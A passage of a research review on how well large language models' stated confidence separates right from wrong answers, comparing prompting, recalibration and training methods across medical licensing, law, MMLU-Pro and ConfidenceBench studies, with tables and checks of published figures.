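*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on questions in arithmetic, common sense, law and other subjects. When asked simply for an answer and a confidence rating, the models mostly gave ratings between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. GPT-4 did best, with an average AUROC of 0.63. On professional law questions it scored 0.61, while the other four models scored between 0.47 and 0.53.

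They then tried four other prompts. One told the model to reason step by step before answering. Another had it rate its confidence in each step of its reasoning and multiplied the ratings, so three steps at 90% gave 73%. "Self-probing" showed the model the question and its answer in a new chat and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The "Top-K" prompt asked for several best guesses with a probability for each, which makes the model consider alternatives before it gives a number.

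For GPT-3.5, the table compares two of these prompts with the plain request. The last row uses sample consistency instead of stated confidence. The averages cover five question sets, including law.

| Method | ECE, law | AUROC, law | ECE, average | AUROC, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning first | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Several guesses | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
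| Agreement of five answers | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.73 |

Having the model reason before answering reduced the average calibration error by more than a third but left the AUROC unchanged. The model got more answers right while its ratings stayed between 80% and 100%, so the ratings were closer to its accuracy but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In an extreme case, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning got 93.6% of a set of school mathematics questions right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its ratings could not be used to find its errors because they were all the same.

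Asking for several guesses improved both measures, but the AUROC on law questions was still low, at 0.59. No prompt was best for every model and subject. Self-probing had the most consistent advantage for GPT-4, and asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5.

*Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration* (2024) proposes a prompt for medical questions that has the model rate how typical the patient's symptoms or the whole scenario is, then give its answer and confidence. This is meant to make the model less certain about unfamiliar cases. It could help confidence scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones if models make more errors on unusual cases, but it can't reveal an error on a case that looks typical.

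### Why another early study was more favourable

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 on trivia, science questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than what they call the model's conditional probability. Because many providers did not supply token probabilities, they estimated this probability by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer appeared, so they were comparing stated confidence with consistency across samples.

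The table gives the calibration error for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Model and questions | Agreement of ten answers | One guess with a rating | Four guesses with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, trivia | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| GPT-3.5, science | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-3.5, misconceptions | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
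| GPT-4, misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

These results are consistent with the finding that models are overconfident. Stated confidence can be better calibrated than an alternative and still be much too high, as it was on the science questions. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its sample consistency is 100%, so even a stated confidence of 90% is closer to the truth. Question difficulty also matters, because ratings that stay near 90% whatever the subject will match accuracy on easy trivia but far exceed it on hard mathematics or law.

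For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Tian and colleagues found little difference between stated confidence and sample consistency in how well they ranked answers to the trivia and science questions. They measured this with the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, which shows how accurate the model is on its most confident 10% of answers, its most confident 20%, and so on. For GPT-4 on trivia, this area was 0.950 for sample consistency, 0.937 for a single stated rating and 0.959 with four guesses. Unlike AUROC, this area rises with overall accuracy, so a model that was right 90% of the time and rated its answers at random would score about 0.90. On the questions about misconceptions, a single stated rating did clearly better than sample consistency, with an area of 0.622 against 0.462 for GPT-4 and 0.545 against 0.418 for GPT-3.5.

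Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its confidence as a phrase such as "likely" instead of a number, and converted the phrases to percentages using a survey of 123 people. Switching to phrases raised GPT-4's calibration error from 0.024 to 0.051 on trivia questions and lowered it from 0.201 to 0.148 on science questions.

### Asking before or after the answer

A model that rates its confidence before answering has no answer to assess, so it can judge only how hard the question looks. Hanss, Sarma and colleagues (2025) asked for confidence first in *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, using 150 questions from a review book for the American psychiatry certification exam. They showed GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each question and asked how likely the model was, from 1 to 100, to produce an accurate and relevant response. The models answered the questions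 in separate requests.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean rating when right | Mean rating when wrong | Published correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.0% | 72.8 | 70.9 | 0.211 (P = 0.009) |
| GPT-4 | 84.0% | 30.8 | 24.1 | −0.004 (P = 0.98) |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 82.0 | 81.8 | −0.082 (P = 0.32) |

The ratings barely tracked correctness for any of the three models, although the published figures are inconsistent. The abstract describes GPT-3.5's correlation as negative, while the results section gives it as positive. The mean ratings support a positive correlation, but of about 0.15 rather than the reported 0.21. For the other two models, the reported correlations are slightly negative even though the mean rating was slightly higher for right answers.

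GPT-4 rated its confidence below 20 on 65% of the questions it got right and 63% of those it got wrong, which gives an AUROC of 0.49 at that cut-off. The standard deviation of its ratings was about 42, close to the highest possible for such a low average, so nearly all of them must have been near 1 or near 100. The model may have interpreted the request differently from one question to the next. Its average confidence was far below its accuracy, and its ratings were no more informative than those of an overconfident model.

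The same models' repeated answers were much more informative. GPT-4 gave the same answer in all ten trials on 90% of the questions it got right and 25% of those it got wrong, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.83. For GPT-4o, the figures were 82% and 26%, for an AUROC of 0.78. Hanss and colleagues listed the model's previous answers in each repeated prompt to encourage variation, so repetition without that list might work less well.

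Hanss and colleagues asked for ratings only before the answer, so their results can't show whether the order made a difference. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) has the same limitation, because its prompt requires the confidence on one line and the answer letter on the next. That prompt also limits the confidence to 99% and tells the model to avoid 100% unless it is absolutely certain. These instructions can lower the highest ratings, but they give the model no new information about which answers deserve lower ones.

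Tian and colleagues tested timing more directly by asking GPT-3.5 either for an answer and a rating in one reply, or for the answer first and the rating in a second round. Asking in a second round made calibration worse on all three question sets. Calibration error rose from 0.068 to 0.131 on trivia and from 0.234 to 0.340 on science. The ranking of answers also got slightly worse. When they asked for two guesses instead of one, the difference nearly disappeared on trivia and shrank on the other sets. The test covers only one old model, so it shows that timing can matter but not which order is best for current models.

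### Whose answer the model is rating

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers that show which parts came from the user and which from the model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used these markers to test whether a model rates an answer higher when the answer appears to be its own.

In one version, the user asks a multiple-choice question, the assistant's turn contains an answer such as B, and the user then asks for confidence in that answer. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the answer B, followed by the request for confidence. The researchers did this for all four options of every question, whichever one the model would have chosen, so the model's "own" answer was usually one that the researchers had written into its turn.

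The study tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3) on MMLU, a general benchmark with questions from 57 subjects. Fifteen of the eighteen reported accuracies are multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the study used five questions per subject, or 285 in total. It measured confidence as a percentage, as one of seven verbal labels from "very low" to "very high", and as the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether the answer was correct. The researchers later repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2.

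The table shows how many percentage points higher the average confidence was when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

| Model | Stated percentage | Verbal label | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 23.7 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.5 | 41.6 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 35.4 | 46.1 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.1 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.1 | 19.8 | 15.8 |
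| Average of the six | 18.1 | 26.8 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.2 | 22.2 | 7.6 |

Every difference is positive and statistically significant. According to the abstract, models give "up to 26% higher confidence" to their own responses, but that figure is roughly the average for verbal labels, and the largest single increase is 46 points. The effect also appeared on other kinds of question. For stated percentages, it averaged 10 points on mathematics questions, 8 on questions about common misconceptions, and 17 on MMLU questions without answer options.

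The effect varies so much between models that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. It may also be smaller on a licensing exam, for two reasons. Some of the effect may come from slight differences in wording, since one version asks about "your answer" while the other asks about "the answer" and introduces the text as a question "with answer". More importantly, three of the four options are wrong, and the model would not have chosen most of them. In an ordinary test it rates only the answer it chose, often at 90% or more, which leaves little room for the rating to rise.

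As a simple remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest sending the model's answer back as part of the user's message before asking for confidence. For stated percentages, this reduced the average ECE across the six models from 0.61 to 0.43, which is still very large. Exactly one of the four options is right each time, so a model could reach an ECE of zero by stating 25% for every option. Instead, depending on the measure, the models' confidence in the four options added up to an average of 135% to 243% with the answers in the user's message, and 198% to 315% with the answers in the assistant's turn.

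They do not report AUROCs, and their plots generally show no clear separation between right and wrong answers. Their Brier scores suggest that this was not true of every model, however. Rearranging the formula for the Brier score gives

resolution = miscalibration + ¼ × ¾ − Brier score

and miscalibration cannot be less than the square of the ECE. For Qwen3 30B's verbal labels, the resolution was therefore at least 0.14 out of a possible 0.19 when the answer was in the user's message. With the answer in the assistant's turn, the same calculation guarantees only 0.02. Changing the attribution probably did more than lower this model's average. For Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, the guaranteed resolution is below 0.02 in both versions.

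However, high resolution in this experiment means that the ratings separate right options from wrong ones. A model that answers 83% of the questions correctly, as Qwen3 30B did, can achieve this by rating the option it would choose high and the rest low. A user who receives only the chosen answer needs the rating to show whether that answer is among the 17% the model gets wrong, which the experiment did not test.

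Other researchers already use prompts similar to the proposed remedy. Self-probing moves the answer to a new chat, which hides its origin, and Boie and colleagues' second request refers only to "the proposed answer". That wording may have contributed to the fairly low calibration errors they found, but they tried no other wording.

### Several specialists and consistency checks

Martinez (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, tried to improve the calibration of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical exam questions by having it check its own explanations. The model answered each question four times, prompted once each as a lung specialist, a cardiologist, a neurologist and a gastroenterologist. Each time, it explained its answer and stated its confidence.

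The model then wrote four questions about factual claims in each explanation. It answered them once without seeing the explanation and once with the explanation in view. A program compared the words in each pair of answers and counted the pairs that differed too much. The new confidence was

checked confidence = stated confidence × (1 − share of inconsistent pairs)

If a specialist stated 90% confidence and one of the four pairs was inconsistent, its checked confidence was 67.5%. The system chose the option with the highest total checked confidence across the specialists, then calculated a final confidence from the number of votes for that option and the scores for those votes.

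Martinez tested each part separately. These are the results on 250 questions from MedQA, a collection modelled on the US licensing exam.

| Version | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 54.4% | 89.9% | 0.355 | 0.574 |
| One specialist with checks | 54.4% | 42.4% | 0.178 | 0.556 |
| Four specialists | 57.2% | 90.5% | 0.336 | 0.587 |
| Four specialists with checks | 59.2% | 56.9% | 0.091 | 0.630 |

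The checks reduced the calibration error mainly by lowering the average confidence. They cut one specialist's mean confidence by more than half, which turned an overconfident model into an underconfident one, while its AUROC fell slightly. A cut that large means the program treated roughly half of the pairs as inconsistent. Because it compared words rather than meanings, some of those pairs probably made the same point in different words.

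The full system's ECE of 0.091 is a large improvement on 0.355, but stating 57% confidence for every answer would have given an ECE of about 0.02. Halving the ratings suits questions the model gets right about half the time. On an exam where the model was right 90% of the time, the same cut could leave its confidence far too low, unless the checks found many fewer inconsistencies.

It is less certain whether the full system improved discrimination. Its AUROC was higher than the single specialist's on all four question sets, by between 0.017 and 0.108. The largest increase, from 0.537 to 0.645, was on a set of 100 MedQA questions. One specialist with checks did better on that set (0.678), but adding only the checks lowered the AUROC on the other three. The 95% intervals for one specialist and for the full system overlap on every set, and Martinez describes the AUROC gains as directional, not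 conclusive. Some of the published intervals are also wrong. On the two sets of Indian exam questions, the single specialist's ECE of 0.469 is outside its 95% interval.

Martinez selected questions on which the specialists tended to disagree. This makes the test unusually hard and removes many of the questions where agreement between specialists would have indicated a right answer, so the full system might discriminate better on a complete exam. But the system needs about 16 times as many model calls as a single answer, and Martinez did not compare it with asking the same question 16 times. As the previous section showed, repeated answers alone often separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.63.

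### Correcting the ratings afterwards

Someone with a set of graded answers can correct a model's ratings without changing the model or the prompt. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight open models from three families, on questions about medical images such as X-rays and brain scans. All eight models were overconfident, and larger models were not consistently better calibrated than smaller ones. Most changes to the prompt did not reliably help. Asking for several guesses was again the exception, but it still left a calibration error of 0.36 on questions without answer options.

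Platt scaling worked much better. It fits a curve that converts each confidence rating to the share of answers with that rating that are correct. In the medium-sized models, it reduced the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.24 to 0.04 on questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, and from 0.42 to 0.04 on open-ended questions.

The correction did not change the AUROC, because the curve always rises and so keeps the answers' ratings in the same order. Qwen3-VL-8B had an AUROC of 0.600 on the fixed-answer questions both before and after its calibration improved.

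To change how answers rank by confidence, Byun and colleagues added a second signal that estimates whether the answer depends on the image. Programs that check for this compare a model's output before and after someone alters the image. If the output barely changes, the model may have answered from the wording of the question alone. Combining this signal with stated confidence raised the AUROC on open-ended questions by an average of 0.10. On fixed-answer questions, which are closer to a licensing exam, the gains were small. Among the three medium-sized models, the AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.608 for one and from 0.522 to 0.545 for another, but fell from 0.558 to 0.547 for the third.

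### Training a model to rate itself

A developer can also train a model to state accurate confidence by penalising it with the Brier score. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states c, the expected penalty is

p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c²

which is smallest when c equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.30 if the model states 100%, 0.25 if it states 90%, and 0.21 if it states 70%. A model can therefore reduce its penalty only by stating its real chance of being right as closely as it can.

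Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, applied this principle to two small multimodal models, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They describe earlier methods, including Rewarding Doubt and ReCalibrate, that reward text-only models with similar scoring rules, but they know of no earlier work that trained multimodal models to state calibrated confidence on medical questions.

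One experiment had the model answer each of 4,000 training questions ten times and used the share of right answers as the target for its confidence, so seven right answers out of ten meant a target of 70%. The experiment repeated this with a black image instead of the real one, with different wrong options, and with both changes. The training then pushed the model's confidence to fall as much as its accuracy did when the image or the familiar options were missing. It also kept the model's answers close to those of the original model.

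They trained on OmniMedVQA and tested on new questions from the same benchmark and on two others, PMC-VQA and MedXpertQA.

| Model and benchmark | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, OmniMedVQA | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.628 | 0.926 |
| MedGemma, PMC-VQA | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.533 | 0.640 |
| MedGemma, MedXpertQA | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.486 | 0.514 |
| Qwen2-VL, OmniMedVQA | 0.381 | 0.136 | 0.567 | 0.884 |
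| Qwen2-VL, PMC-VQA | 0.504 | 0.058 | 0.517 | 0.703 |
| Qwen2-VL, MedXpertQA | 0.790 | 0.314 | 0.501 | 0.487 |

On OmniMedVQA, the training clearly improved discrimination. MedGemma's AUROC rose to 0.93 even though its calibration error got slightly worse, so lower average confidence cannot explain the gain. On PMC-VQA, which the models had not trained on, the gain was smaller but still substantial. On MedXpertQA, the calibration error fell sharply while the AUROC stayed at chance, so there the training only lowered average confidence.

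The models got 19% to 24% of the MedXpertQA questions right, which is close to guessing. Senoglu and colleagues argue that this leaves too little signal for any method of stating confidence to work. The result may not apply to a stronger model that gets most of them right.

Their comparison with other methods shows that a low calibration error can be misleading. SteerConf, which asks for confidence with several differently worded instructions and combines the replies, had an ECE of 0.050 with MedGemma on OmniMedVQA, compared with 0.184 for their own method. But SteerConf's AUROC was worse, at 0.69 compared with 0.93. Its ratings were mostly close to the model's overall accuracy on that benchmark, which kept its ECE low. On the harder benchmarks, where accuracy was lower, its ECE rose to 0.30 and 0.49.

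The large gain on OmniMedVQA carried over only partly to PMC-VQA, so some of it may come from the model learning which kinds of OmniMedVQA questions it tends to get wrong. Both models are also small, and the result may not hold for larger ones. Users of a commercial chatbot cannot retrain it this way.

### Explanations for the weak ratings

Xiong and colleagues suggest that models imitate how people express confidence. People tend to use round numbers and often say they are 90% or 95% sure, and models learn from text that people wrote. Bentegeac and colleagues repeat this suggestion for medical questions. The suggestion fits the multiples of 5 and the crowding between 80 and 100 in models' ratings, but this resemblance is the only evidence so far. A proper test would change how often such phrases appear in the training text and check whether the model's ratings change too.

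Experiments provide evidence that post-training contributes to miscalibration. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give replies that people prefer. Tian and colleagues found that training on human preferences generally made Llama 2 70B's token probabilities less well calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of their six models and found that the average ECE of the option probabilities rose from 0.06 to 0.19. Adding the chat format raised it to 0.22.

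Post-training explains less about stated confidence, which was already poorly calibrated in base models. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked base models for a percentage, the average ECE was 0.39, compared with 0.61 for post-trained models in the chat format. The 0.39 may partly reflect a failure to follow the instruction, since base models have not been trained to answer such requests. In the licensing exam studies, chat models' token probabilities still carried information about which answers were wrong, so post-training does not seem to remove this information, even though stated confidence fails to convey it.

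Bias towards the model's own answer has the most direct support, because the researchers changed little except who appeared to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues interpret the bias as a kind of self-consistency, in which the model treats having given an answer as evidence that it is right. This interpretation fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts whether a model will keep its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. But the bias in stated percentages ranges from 1.5 to 35 points, so it cannot be the main cause of overconfidence in every model.

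These explanations mostly concern why ratings are too high, not why they differ so little between right and wrong answers. The training results suggest a simpler reason for the small difference. Nothing in a model's usual training makes it connect the number it states with its chance of being right. When Senoglu and colleagues trained that connection directly, the same models' ratings became much more informative on two of the three benchmarks. This supports the idea that models can learn to report more than they normally do, but no one has yet shown this for a large model on a text-only licensing exam.

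## Tests on law questions and general question sets

There is little evidence on stated confidence outside health care, and most of it concerns law. Studies with general question sets cover newer models and report a stronger link between confidence and accuracy than the medical studies do, though much of that link comes from comparing easy questions with hard ones.

### Law questions

Many American lawyers qualify through the Uniform Bar Exam. Half of it is the Multistate Bar Examination, a six-hour test with 200 multiple-choice questions (Eric Martinez, *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, 2024). The other half is written work, including essays and practical tasks such as drafting client letters (*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, 2025).

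Researchers who test stated confidence have instead used law questions from MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. These questions resemble the multiple-choice half of the bar exam in format, but MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, while the bar exam has four. Neither set has a pass mark, and results on them can't show how well a model's stated confidence would track correctness on the written half.

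In 2023, Xiong and colleagues tested five models on law questions from MMLU. GPT-4's AUROC was 0.61, the same as Bentegeac and colleagues later found for it on US medical licensing questions. Its ECE was 0.17, compared with 0.42 to 0.48 for the other four models, whose AUROCs were near 0.5. In a further test, GPT-4 answered each question five times, each time giving several guesses with confidence ratings. Agreement between the five replies had an AUROC of 0.66. Weighting each reply by its stated confidence raised this slightly, to 0.68.

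More recently, *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probability on 7,870 MMLU-Pro questions in nine subjects, including 1,101 on law. The comparison was a preliminary step in a paper mainly about getting models to decline questions they are likely to get wrong. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered each question ten times, and the researchers took its most common answer and the median of each confidence measure. They repeated the test with five wordings of the prompt. The table averages the five wordings for four of the subjects.

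| Subject | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, token | Brier, stated | Brier, token | Brier of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 80.8% | 0.131 | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.175 | 0.155 |
| Psychology | 73.8% | 0.187 | 0.229 | 0.220 | 0.247 | 0.194 |
| Engineering | 41.4% | 0.479 | 0.323 | 0.461 | 0.452 | 0.243 |
| Law | 39.0% | 0.463 | 0.275 | 0.452 | 0.537 | 0.238 |

GPT-4o mini's stated confidence was far too high on law. Its accuracy was 42 points lower on law than on biology, but its average confidence was only about nine points lower (about 85% compared with 94%), assuming it was overconfident at every confidence level.

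Zong and colleagues give no AUROC for law. GPT-4o mini's Brier score was almost exactly the 0.45 that a model with 39% accuracy would get by stating 85% confidence in every answer. The published figures therefore provide no evidence that its ratings separated right legal answers from wrong ones, though they may have, because ratings that differ by only a point or two can still be higher for right answers.

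They conclude that stated confidence and token probability perform comparably, but the law results are inconclusive because token probability has the better ECE while stated confidence has the better Brier score. The token figures also conflict. For four of the five wordings, the ECE is between 0.23 and 0.26 and the Brier score is between 0.55 and 0.57. With 39% accuracy and an ECE that low, the Brier score could not be much above 0.5, so the two measures may come from different sets of replies. The margins of error on law are also too narrow. The error rate has a margin of about one percentage point, which would be right for 11,010 separate questions. But the replies are not independent, since there are ten for each of 1,101 questions, and the correct margin is about three points.

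*GPT Takes the Bar Exam* tested GPT-3.5 on a complete practice version of the Multistate Bar Examination, but had it rank the options instead of rating its confidence. The model's first choice was right 50.3% of the time, and one of its top two was right 71% of the time. When the first choice was wrong, the second was therefore right about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick from the remaining three. The ranking contained some information about those remaining options, but a user can't use it to identify which first choices are wrong, because every question has a first choice.

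Even a good result on bar questions would be weak evidence of a similar result in legal work. Martinez points out that the Uniform Bar Exam does not test the law of any particular American jurisdiction, and that practising law does not consist of answering multiple-choice questions.

### Pharmacy, dentistry, engineering and accounting

Studies of pharmacy and dental exams have concentrated on scores. *Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Dental Licensing Examinations* (Chau, Thu and colleagues, 2024) measured the accuracy of two versions of ChatGPT on 1,461 questions from American and British preparation books. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) compared five chatbots on 480 practice questions for China's pharmacist exam, including differences between subjects and question types. García-Hidalgo and colleagues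 asked for certainty ratings on Spain's pharmacy and psychology exams, but testing whether those ratings tracked correctness was not among their stated aims, which were to describe accuracy, choices of wrong options and whether the same questions are hard for models and people.

These studies do not show whether stated confidence tracks correctness on licensing exams for pharmacists, dentists or psychologists. The MMLU-Pro results are a weak substitute for results on engineering exams, because they come from a general benchmark and include no AUROC. There are no such results for accounting, which Zong and colleagues did not include among their nine subjects.

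### Confidence on easy and hard question sets

Michael and colleagues preregistered their analysis plan and tested eleven models on six question sets. Five of the models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, are reasoning models. The researchers kept only the 6,298 questions that every model answered in a usable form. The table gives plain averages over the eleven models, with overconfidence in percentage points.

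| Question set | Task | Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia | 995 | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension from a college admission test | 173 | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 82.0% | 92.4% | 10.5 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from the law school admission test | 86 | 58.6% | 84.0% | 25.5 |
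| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 751 | 53.4% | 60.6% | 7.2 |
| HaluEval | Rating an answer the researchers supplied | 1,790 | 52.1% | 68.9% | 16.8 |

Overall, they report a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. Weighting the six sets by size gives lower figures, 81% and 72%, but the same nine-point difference. When they pooled the models' answers within each set, accuracy generally rose strongly with confidence.

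The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have long observed it in people. Michael and colleagues explain that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder, so overconfidence grows.

A model can be more confident on the question set where it does worse. GPT-4o got 36% of the LSAT puzzles right with a mean confidence of 86%, and 93% of the reading questions right with a mean confidence of 79%. The LSAT puzzles need logic but no legal knowledge, so they are not evidence about the bar exam.

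HaluEval differs in that the models rated answers the researchers supplied, 52% of which were true. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence averaged 96%. Even if it had rated every true answer 100%, its average for false answers would have been 91%, so its averages for true and false answers differed by at most nine points. The prompt described each answer as the model's own, which may have raised the ratings, given the bias Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. But o3 received the same prompt, and its confidence averaged 54%, with an ECE of only 0.02.

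Michael and colleagues created LifeEval to control the difficulty exactly. They gave each model a person's sex and minimum age and asked it to predict the person's age at death. The model also stated the probability that its prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and official life tables supplied the actual probability. The models' confidence averaged 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the actual probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92.0%.

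The reasoning models did much better on this task, with an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the actual probability, compared with 0.48 for the other six models. They also gave finer ratings, with 61% in multiples of five compared with 91% for the others. Individual models differed widely, with Gemini 2.5 Pro using multiples of five 18% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 using them 99% of the time.

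Some reasoning models had probably memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues had a language model check the replies, and it found strong signs of memorisation in half or more of the replies from o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found almost none in replies from the two Claude reasoning models, which were also fairly well calibrated (ECEs of 0.04 and 0.06), so memorisation can't fully explain the reasoning models' calibration.

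The correlation of 0.94 is far higher than any found on a licensing exam, but LifeEval is an easier test of self-assessment. Each question includes the margin, so a model can rate a one-year margin as harder than a 20-year one. On an exam, the model has to estimate whether its answer contains a mistake.

### Tracking difficulty without finding errors

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions, gets 90 right and states 95% confidence in every answer. It then answers 100 hard questions, gets 50 right and states 75% confidence in every answer. Within each set, its stated confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so the AUROC is 0.5.

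Combining the sets makes the same ratings look informative. The combined set has 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones, which make 8,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher rating in 4,500 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher rating in 500, and 3,400 are ties. The AUROC is (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400, or 0.74. The mean confidence is 88% for right answers and 78% for wrong ones. A plot of accuracy against confidence would slope clearly upward, although the ratings only distinguish the harder set from the easier one.

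For sets of equal size, the relation between confidence and correctness splits into two parts:

pooled covariance = average covariance within the sets + covariance between the sets' averages

In the example, the first part is zero, so the whole relation comes from the second. In each set, average confidence differs from its overall mean by 0.10 and accuracy differs from its overall mean by 0.20, so the covariance is 0.02. Dividing this by 0.70 × 0.30 gives the confidence gap of 9.5 points.

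The strong relation that Michael and colleagues found is compatible with the weak results on medical exams, because part of their data combines questions of very different difficulty, and they report no AUROC or confidence gap for any single set. A single exam also has easy and hard topics, so a model that lowered its confidence on the hard ones would flag some of its errors. But this would help less than in the combined data, because the questions on one exam probably differ less in difficulty than science trivia differs from logic puzzles.

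### ConfidenceBench

For a test of more recent models, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, used 200 multiple-choice questions that they wrote themselves and kept private, so that models could not have seen them in training. There were 50 of each of four kinds:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over the mug it was in
- calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer
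- word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book
- "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day

Fifteen models answered every question three times and stated the probability that their answer was right, from 0 to 100. The prompt explained that 25 meant a random guess. The main measure was the Brier score. The baseline was 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. The table includes the best models, the five that did worse than the baseline, and a human volunteer. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and shows the Brier score each would get by stating that accuracy on every question.

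| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
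| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

A model can do worse than the baseline even when its confidence is useful, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. Compared with a constant confidence equal to each model's own accuracy, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash do slightly better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro does about the same. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still does far worse, although it was one of the newest models. Nearly all its ratings were either close to 25% or above 80%, and they had little relation to its accuracy.

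ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. The Brier scores barely support this, since Claude Opus 4.6 comes first only before rounding, and both models' scores varied more than that between runs. The last column gives a better reason to think Claude's ratings were more informative. Its score was 0.079 better than a constant's, while Gemini's was 0.040 better. Gemini's higher accuracy made up the difference.

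The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, had a lower ECE (0.053) than any model. However, the volunteer's published scores for the four kinds of question average 66%, not 70.5%, so at least one figure is wrong. One person is a weak basis for comparing models with people. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) used a sample of people, who got 66% of the questions right and thought they had got 70% right. Models with similar accuracy were much more overconfident. But when people were completely sure of an answer, they were about as overconfident as GPT-4o.

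Claude Opus 4.6's ratings on ConfidenceBench clearly separated right answers from wrong ones, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the weak medical results no longer apply to the best models. The benchmark mixes very different kinds of question, so a model can do well by recognising the kind. Suppose a model got 40% of the unknowable questions right and 88% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 76%. If it stated 40% confidence on every unknowable question and 88% on every other question, its Brier score would be 0.139, compared with 0.182 if it stated 76% throughout. That difference is more than half of Claude's improvement over a constant rating, even though the model's ratings would not separate right answers from wrong ones within either group.

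ConfidenceBench shows that some recent models lower their confidence when they have no way of knowing the answer, such as the colour of a kiosk or the fifth word of a chapter. Licensing exams instead test professional knowledge that a trained candidate is supposed to have, and a model's errors often come from choosing a plausible but wrong option. ConfidenceBench does not test whether models would also lower their confidence after misreading a patient's symptoms or applying the wrong legal rule.

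## What happens when people or rules rely on stated confidence

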